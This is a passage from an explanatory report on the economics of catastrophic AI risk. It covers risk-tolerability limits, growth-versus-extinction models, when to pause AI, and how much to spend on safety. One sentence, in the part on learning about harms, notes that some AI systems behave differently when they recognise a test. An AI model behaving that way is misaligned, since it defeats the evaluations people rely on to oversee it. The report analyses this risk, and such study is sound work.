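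The extended limits have the opposite problem. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is 8,000 times as often as a limit of 1 in 800 billion per year would allow. No developer could show that a risk was that small, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be much greater, so the limit would in effect be a ban. HSE warns that its figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a stadium. The figure also applies to single industrial sites, whose benefits are small compared with those that AI might bring.

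Some people would accept a ban. Survivors of an industrial accident can rebuild and learn from it, but extinction would leave no survivors and no future generations. HSE gives extra weight to harm that affects future generations, and believes society considers some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Jackson and colleagues point out that treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on a similar idea, that some risks call for prohibition.

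Joseph Carlsmith's first estimate, a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, works out at about 1 in 1,000 a year. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's annual risk of dying in it would be ten times HSE's limit for the public, the loosest of the limits. Anyone who finds the estimate plausible therefore can't claim that a British regulator would normally tolerate the risk, though they could argue that AI is an exceptional case.

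Small risks add up, as with the 40 AI models in the earlier example, so whoever sets a limit also has to specify whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole world. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns one company at a time.

### Who may set the limit

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where companies mostly define the acceptable risk themselves and also show that they meet it. Caputo and colleagues think governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable, partly because companies under competitive pressure may cut corners.

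Britain made its risk limits public in response to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. Layfield said people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation, and recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he also held that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

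Public concern about a risk may not match its death rate. Four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and three years later Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people. HSE acknowledges that the historical death rate was low and that regulators normally reserve licences for much more dangerous work. But people expected more care from organisations looking after other people's children. A regulator that asks for the public's view can't ignore it whenever it conflicts with the estimated risk, though someone who cares only about expected deaths may see the licensing as a mistake.

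Consent also affects the limit. HSE's limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Workers have at least some choice about the job and are paid for it. By that standard, an AI company's engineers could reasonably accept a risk that the company should not impose on the public.

No company could ask everyone on Earth to consent to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and if one refusal could stop a project, hardly any technology could go ahead. In practice, governments consent for their citizens, who can vote them out. This works fairly well for a chemical plant on Canvey Island, because most of the people in danger live in the country that sets the risk limit, but it works badly for an AI system that could cause deaths worldwide. The American or Chinese government might accept a risk for its people in return for jobs,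 income and security, but citizens of Kenya or Peru would face the same risk without having voted for either government, and might get far less of the benefit. An international limit would give their governments a say, but only if the countries with leading AI companies agreed to be bound by it.

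## Whether to proceed: growth weighed against catastrophe

HSE's upper limits on risk apply almost regardless of an activity's benefits. The possible benefits of advanced AI are so large that some economists prefer to weigh them directly against the danger. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models an AI that makes everyone richer while it runs but might kill everyone at any moment, and calculates when society should switch it off.

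### What another dollar is worth

Whether to proceed depends heavily on how much people gain from getting richer when they are already rich. The curve of **utility**, the economists' term for well-being, against consumption rises steeply at first and then flattens. γ (gamma) measures this curvature and is the same quantity as Weitzman's risk aversion, η.

If γ is 1, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before, so utility approaches an upper limit. In the table, death has a utility of 0 and an average American's life today has a utility of 6.

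| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as high | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

The starting value of 6 comes from the value of a statistical life. Jones assumes this is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes. With γ at 2, that American already has six-sevenths of the utility that unlimited money could provide, so more consumption can add little compared with what a catastrophe could take away.

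### When to switch the AI off

Suppose society runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). The hazard rate of extinction is δ, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c for ever. Expected utility is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

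Now consider running the AI for one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, which is δ × u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by a fraction g. If u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar, that adds g × c × u′(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, and rearranging gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer, because each dollar matters less to them while being alive matters at least as much. Society should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

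Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the long-run American rate, and δ is 1 per cent a year. The AI should run until the value of a year of life reaches 10. If γ is 1, that value is 6 + log(c/c₀), so consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. If γ is 2, the value is 7c/c₀ − 1, and consumption only has to grow by 57 per cent.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
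|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones gives the results for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 uses the same formula. The blogger harsimony (2024) puts measured γ at around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*.

If δ is 2 per cent instead, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start the AI, whichever row applies. With log utility, doubling the hazard rate therefore cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", and no current method of estimating AI risk can distinguish 1 per cent a year from 2 per cent.

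Wrongly adopting the 40-year policy also loses more utility than wrongly stopping early. On the scale in the first table, the policy raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7 if γ is 1, but lowers it to 4.7 if γ is 2, which is 1.4 points less than stopping after 4.5 years would give. A society that stopped after 4.5 years because it wrongly assumed γ was 2 would reach about 6.2, half a point less than the 40-year policy would give. Anyone unsure about γ therefore has a reason to lean towards the shorter run.

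### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's richer version has more realistic timing. Society makes a single choice to adopt AI or do without it for ever. Adoption brings a one-off risk of extinction, and survivors then enjoy faster growth year after year. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year after allowing for births. Adding the death rate makes each year count for 2 per cent less than the one before. If γ is 2, a person's future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. Raising growth to 10 per cent increases this value to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342, which justifies a risk of 4.9 per cent. Even a "singularity" that delivered infinite consumption at once would only raise the value to 350 and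 the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

AI might also help cure diseases. If it halved the death rate, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200, and the future with 10 per cent growth would be worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458. The acceptable risk would then increase to 29 per cent.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
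| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra money adds little to the wellbeing of people who are already near its maximum, whereas extra years give them more time at that level. Longer life would justify a 25 per cent risk even with no extra consumption (1 − 0.015/0.02). But this figure assumes that death rates would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved them in 50 years, the benefit of AI is only that it halves them sooner.

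In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the medical argument much further. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

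The 97 per cent figure treats one life of 1,400 years as equal to 35 lives of 40 years. Few people would take that gamble themselves. Bostrom later adds discounting and diminishing value for extra years. With the same life expectancies, discounting alone at 3 per cent a year lowers the limit to about 44 per cent. That is still far above anything in the previous section, and almost all of it depends on a guess about future medicine.

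### Testing the premises

Jones gives death a utility of zero, which is only a choice of scale, but he also assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as everyone's individual deaths added together. He acknowledges that his planner is indifferent between the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, and that many people would consider the second worse. If extinction were twice as bad as the separate deaths, the starting value of 6 would become 12, and society should never run the AI, even at a hazard rate of 1 per cent. A loss of control that left people alive in misery could also have a utility below zero.

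In the simple version, the number of people in future generations does not affect the acceptable risk. Each of them would lose a life in a catastrophe and enjoy the extra consumption otherwise, so their number multiplies the loss and the gain equally. In the richer version, future generations do matter, because growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually make them rich without AI. If γ is 2 and the combined rate for discounting and deaths falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

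If AI lengthens lives, patience has the opposite effect. In one of Jones's examples with very little discounting, the acceptable risk is 3 per cent if AI leaves death rates alone and 91 per cent if it halves them. This is partly because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster for ever. harsimony tested how much the treatment of population matters, starting from a case in which Jones's version gives an acceptable risk of 30 per cent. Letting AI double population growth raised this to 52 per cent, while giving extra people sharply diminishing value cut it to 8 per cent. A third variant gave 36 per cent, but it uses the logarithm of population and sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's world starts out worth no more than an empty one.

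The planner also decides for everyone, but people would disagree about the decision even if they agreed on the risk. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to somebody who consumes half as much as the average American. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent, that person would want to run the AI for more than five years, while the average American would never want to start it. A planner who uses American averages would therefore be more cautious than most of the world would want. Competition between developers, who may not wait for any planner, is a separate problem.

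Jones treats the hazard rate as fixed, although he notes that safety research might lower it, which could make a delay worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the simple version to include this possibility. Houlden also lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. That change alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 when γ is 1.01, growth with AI is 10 per cent and the hazard rate is 1 per cent.

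Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the hazard rate from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, with AI growth of 30 per cent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the hazard rate to 0.9 per cent. The largest gain was 3.3 per cent. In the other cases, the delay reduced welfare by more than the added safety raised it.

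When the pause could be any length, Houlden originally found that it was best not to pause in most cases. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. It compared only similar pause lengths, so it could miss a beneficial long pause when a short one was harmful. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases where the published table shows no pause. The original conclusion, that a pause requires rapid safety progress and either low curvature or a patient planner, was therefore too strong.

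In Bostrom's version, the best time to launch depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the chance of a fatal launch is 20 per cent and falls at a rate of 20 per cent a year. Meanwhile, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year if they have 40 years left on average. With his life expectancies, the best delay is about three years, by which time the risk has fallen to 11 per cent. If research made no progress, waiting would achieve nothing, and if it made very rapid progress, a few months would be enough. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

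Nobody has measured that speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A developer can cut this to 8 per cent by first putting all its computing power into safety and then following the original development path late, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These figures come from a scenario, not data, but they show how badly a fixed hazard rate could mislead a planner who can wait.

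### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's simple version, the danger ends when the AI stops, and survivors keep their gains in perfect safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because nuclear weapons and engineered germs already exist and would remain dangerous even if all research stopped.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of remaining at a given level of technology **state risk**. To find the cumulative risk, multiply the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there, then add up the results. Suppose the hazard rate from existing technology is 0.5 per cent a year, and defences that will end the danger are 100 years away. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 39 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defences arrive in 50 years and the chance falls to 22 per cent. If progress stops, a catastrophe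 is certain eventually. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help either, even if the hazard rate was lower then, because the world would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

This argument depends on a safe period at the end, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they will give up more consumption for safety. If utility is curved enough and governments respond well, the hazard rate rises at first and later falls towards zero. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. The same curvature that makes Jones's planner cautious about AI therefore also makes a rich future safer.

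**Transition risk**, by contrast, comes from developing something new, such as training an AI system with abilities nobody has seen before. If each such experiment carries its own risk, doing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never doing the most dangerous ones reduces it. A policy response can again make speed preferable, but only under some conditions. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

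These arguments do not support speeding up AI in particular. The result for state risk holds only if all relevant technologies accelerate together, including vaccines as well as germ engineering. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A race in AI alone could be much closer to that example, unless AI also speeds up the defences. AI carries both state risk and transition risk, because developers train new systems while old ones are in use. Slowing down leaves the transition risk unchanged and gives state risk more time to build up, so it makes people safer only if they use the extra time to lower at least one of these risks.

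### Waiting to learn

Jones's planner knows the risk, but in practice people will learn more about it, which can be a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that might turn out to have seriously harmful uses. Industries can adopt it one at a time, but if the harm appears, some of those that have already adopted it will be unable to stop using it. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.

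An industry should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That loss is the current chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the industry can't switch back and by the resulting damage. In the paper's example, people initially see a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if it does, expect it after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8 per cent.

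In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth lengthens the wait because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Their formula implies that the safest industries should start after about nine years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one, so the longer wait applies to the most dangerous uses. Where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

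*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes one assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans assumes that people learn only by using it, and that wider use makes them more likely to discover the harm.

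An example based on Gans's two-period set-up shows the difference. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 30 per cent chance of also doing damage of 4. People who can learn about the harm know for certain by the second period whether it exists. The table gives the expected total over both periods.

| Can society withdraw the AI? | What reveals the harm? | Adopt everywhere now | Wait one period |
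|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only use | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | Time alone | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No | Only use | −0.4 | 0 |
| No | Time alone | −0.4 | 0.7 |

Adopting the AI now has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). If society can withdraw the AI, it will keep using the AI only if the AI proves harmless, which gives the second period an expected value of 0.7. If people can discover the harm only by using the AI, those who wait learn nothing and still have no reason to adopt it. If the harm becomes known over time even without use, those who wait get the 0.7 without the initial loss.

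Partial adoption can be best when people learn about harm only by using AI and can't reverse its adoption. If the chance of harm in the example is 20 per cent, the best first step is to adopt AI in about two-thirds of its possible uses. That gives a good chance of discovering the harm before AI is irreversibly adopted in the remaining uses.

Both assumptions are right about some harms. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how many jobs AI will replace, but testers can measure whether an AI system helps a novice make a virus without releasing the system. Gans has a stronger case for systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, because testing reveals less about them. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, from which society can recover. If the first clear sign of danger is extinction, learning from use has no value. Early use could still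 help if small accidents came first and people could respond to them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that trying the technology in a few industries might be worthwhile for this reason.

### What extinction costs in dollars

Jones compares utilities, so he doesn't need to put a dollar value on humanity. Other analysts do, and their figures differ widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses economic impact as a proxy for the severity of different losses of control, and values extinction at roughly $540 trillion. Multiplying 8 billion people by the $10 million value of a statistical life gives $80,000 trillion, almost 150 times as much.

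The smaller figure works out at about $68,000 per person. Three differences can account for the gap, if average consumption worldwide is taken as a round $10,000 a year:

- The $10 million is an American figure, based on consumption of $40,000 a year. This makes it about four times as high as a figure based on world consumption.
- It covers 40 years of remaining life, whereas $68,000 is less than seven years of average world consumption. This adds a factor of about six.
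- It values each year at about six times what a person consumes, because people would pay far more than a year's spending to stay alive for a year. Economic impact leaves this out.

The price put on extinction can decide whether a safety measure is worth buying. A $1 billion measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $540 million at the lower price and $80 billion at the higher one. For a reduction this small, the higher price is closer to what people would want to pay, although adjusting it for incomes around the world would lower it several-fold. The lower price in effect values people by what they produce or consume, and neither price counts people not yet born.

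As in Weitzman's example, the higher price can't be applied unchanged to large risks. At that price, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would cost everyone 60 per cent of their consumption for ever, and a 50 per cent chance would cost three times what they have. With Jones's utility function and γ set to 2, people would give up about 38 per cent of their consumption to remove the 10 per cent chance and 75 per cent to remove the 50 per cent chance.

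## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2024 model, Jones took the danger from AI as given and asked when society should switch the AI off. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks what share of national income should go into making it safer. His main answer is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That figure depends heavily on an input nobody has measured, and it seems to be much too high because of an error.

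### When to stop spending

Suppose society has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V, discounted by a factor β because they lie in the future. Jones looks for the x that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Another dollar on safety costs u′(c), the utility of consuming it, and reduces the chance of losing βV. Society should stop when the cost and the benefit are equal. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

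s/(1 − s) = ε × δ × v

The ratio of spending to consumption should equal the product of the responsiveness of risk to spending, the risk, and the value of remaining life. The responsiveness, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption.

Jones first tries deliberately low values. A statistical life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumed in 2023. He sets the risk at 1 per cent and suggests that ε is at least 0.01. If ε is 0.01, doubling the spending would cut a 1 per cent risk to about 0.993 per cent. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

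### The full calculation

The responsiveness of risk to spending changes as spending grows, so Jones also specifies a curve. It starts from a risk of 1 per cent over ten years, half of which can't be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what remains of that part, and so on. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

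| Assumptions | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
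| Future people count as much as one more present generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making safety work more effective than in the baseline lowers the best amount, because less money does the job.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2 per cent and varying most of the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent.

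In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the product of three numbers is less than 1, because even the first dollar would then bring less than a dollar of benefit. The numbers are the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to remove all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). At baseline the product is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount would be zero.

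### Ten years of safety for the price of one

The number of years doesn't belong in that test, because spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years buys ten times as much safety as spending it for one year but also costs ten times as much. Jones's formulas include the extra safety but appear to leave out the extra cost, because they measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. Without the factor of ten, the product at baseline is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

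The same problem appears in simple arithmetic. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk the most, buys a reduction worth only about 40 cents.

Large spending can still be justified when the full cost is counted, but only if the risk is much larger. The best amount to spend is 8.3 per cent of GDP if the risk is 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures and expects the danger within about ten years can therefore still defend Jones's totals, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent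 can't, unless safety spending works better than Jones assumes. With the full cost included, the best amount would also be zero in most of his simulations.

### The input that nobody has measured

The 1.8 per cent from the short formula needs the same correction, which reduces it to 0.18 per cent a year. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion, which gives the following amounts.

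| Responsiveness (ε) | Jones's short formula | With ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% of GDP, or $560 billion a year | 0.18%, or $56 billion a year |
| 0.001 | 0.18%, or $56 billion a year | 0.018%, or $5.6 billion a year |

Dividing the responsiveness by ten also divides the best budget by ten. In the full calculation, making spending ten times less effective reduces the best budget to zero, even with Jones's formulas as published. Uncertainty about the value of life matters much less, because few economists would change their estimate of it by a factor of ten.

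The two versions give different results because they assume different returns on the first dollars spent. With a constant ε, going from $1 million to $10 million reduces the risk by as large a fraction as going from $10 billion to $100 billion, so early spending is a bargain. On the full curve, the first $310 billion lowers a 1 per cent risk to only 0.9965 per cent, which seems too pessimistic if any cheap and useful safety measures remain. Suppose that $10 billion of well-chosen research could reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. For 330 million Americans, that reduction would be worth $330 billion, or 33 times the cost. The research would be worth funding even if spending 1 per cent of GDP were not worthwhile.

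Jones says only that 0.01 "seems plausible". The economist Danial Lashkari put two question marks over that number in his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He also asked whether society should plan for the worst plausible probabilities when it can't agree on one set. Doing so wouldn't always mean spending more. If the worst plausible case is a high risk that money can't reduce, a planner who considers only that case would spend nothing.

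### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones argues that such large sums should be taken seriously because Americans have already paid one during the pandemic. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

If the justified spending rises in proportion to the risk, a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 per cent a year for ten years. The annual figure is far below 15.8 per cent, but it is still a very large budget.

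The comparison has several weaknesses. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. The cost should also be compared with the deaths that the precautions prevented, not with the 0.3 per cent, which counts people who died despite them. People who stayed at home were also partly protecting themselves, and they had a fairly clear idea of how staying at home did this. Lashkari notes that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were both well defined, while AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve.

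### What funders spend now

The best public count of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main outside funders. Their totals come to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and many of the figures are estimates. The count also leaves out most government spending and all that AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so the true total is higher, perhaps much higher.

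More than half of the 2026 money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

Even so, $1.85 billion is only about 0.006 per cent of American GDP. One per cent would be almost 170 times as much, and more than all private investment in American AI in 2025, which was $285.9 billion (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). The smallest amount in the table above, $5.6 billion, is about three times what these funders expect to give.

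The field could probably use that much money within a few years. In one small round listed by Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available funded only 33 projects. Coefficient Giving is also advertising for founders to start new organisations, with grants that can exceed $200 million. This suggests it sees a shortage of organisations able to use large sums.

If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $310 billion a year would pay for 620,000 researchers, and nobody could train or supervise that many quickly. Jones's curve does not account for this, because it depends only on the total spent, not on how fast the money arrives. A tenfold increase in one year would almost certainly buy less safety per dollar than the same increase spread over ten years.

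Society can also reduce the risk by developing AI more slowly. If a new AI system would raise national income by 1 per cent next year, delaying it for a year costs 1 per cent of that year's income and requires no extra researchers. In his slides, Jones lists slowing down as a possible strategy. He also settles on a spending target of a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion, which is lower than his model's. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies build AI.

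### An ordinary government calculation

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley deliberately make the same choice in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction because extinction would stop vast numbers of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use is enough.

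They propose a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
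2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

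A reduction of 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, is also small enough for the value of a statistical life to apply.

However, the package is a poor guide to how much to spend on AI, because Shulman and Thornley allot AI safety and governance at most $10 billion over the decade. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To pay for itself, spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would have to lower that chance by almost half a percentage point, about as much as all the removable risk in Jones's baseline. The case for spending a few billion dollars is therefore far stronger than for spending hundreds of billions.

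### Would a government accept the estimate?

In practice, governments do not apply the value of life to speculative risks like these. Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote. They attribute this to people finding such disasters hard to imagine, and to political incentives, since a politician who works to prevent one bears much of the burden and gets little of the benefit. If they are right, the low spending is a mistake rather than evidence against the analysis.

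Officials also have a better reason for caution, which is that the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement that can't be checked against records in the way regulators can check a claim about smoke alarms. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If an agency accepted such claims without further evidence, anyone who said their project cut the risk of extinction by one in a million could ask for up to $2.3 billion, before discounting.

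Shulman and Thornley justify spending on pandemic prevention without relying on speculation. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

AI has no comparable record of disasters, but some safety measures also reduce ordinary harm that officials can count. In the hospital example, halving AI-assisted attacks would be worth $100 million a year even to an official who gave extinction no weight. That benefit would justify a tenth of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI. To justify the rest, the official would need to count reductions in other everyday harms or use an estimate of catastrophic risk that they were willing to defend.

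## Comparing one mitigation with another

The obvious way to spend a safety budget is to rank measures by their savings divided by their cost, then buy from the top of the list down. This works when the measures address separate problems and cost little compared with the whole economy. It can go badly wrong when several measures reduce the same loss, as safeguards against AI misuse often do.

### Two measures for the hospitals

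In the hospital example, attacks that succeed because of an AI model cause an expected loss of $200 million a year. Suppose the health ministry can pay for two measures. Under measure A, the AI developer blocks more requests for help with hacking, which lowers the chance of decisive help from 0.2 to 0.1 and costs $20 million a year. Under measure B, hospitals repair software flaws faster, which lowers the failure rate of their defences from 0.1 to 0.06 and costs $40 million a year.

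| Measures | Expected loss ($ million a year) | Saving | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 120 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B | 60 | 140 | 60 | 80 |

Judged separately, A saves $5 for every dollar spent and B saves $2, so a ministry would buy both and expect to save $180 million, but it would save only $140 million. The savings overlap because some of the attacks that better defences would have stopped no longer get decisive help from the AI model. Once A is in place, B saves only another $40 million, which is what it costs, so measures have to be ranked in combination.

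B's break-even result depends on the baseline loss. The average loss in the Monte Carlo simulation was about $360 million instead of $200 million, and at that level B would add $72 million even with A in place. A company bound by Britain's ALARP rule would have to adopt B at either figure, because the cost of a measure that breaks even is far from grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The table also assumes that B works equally well against the attacks that A doesn't stop. If A mainly stops beginners, the remaining attackers will be more skilled, and B's faster repairs may stop fewer of them. B would then add less than $40 million.

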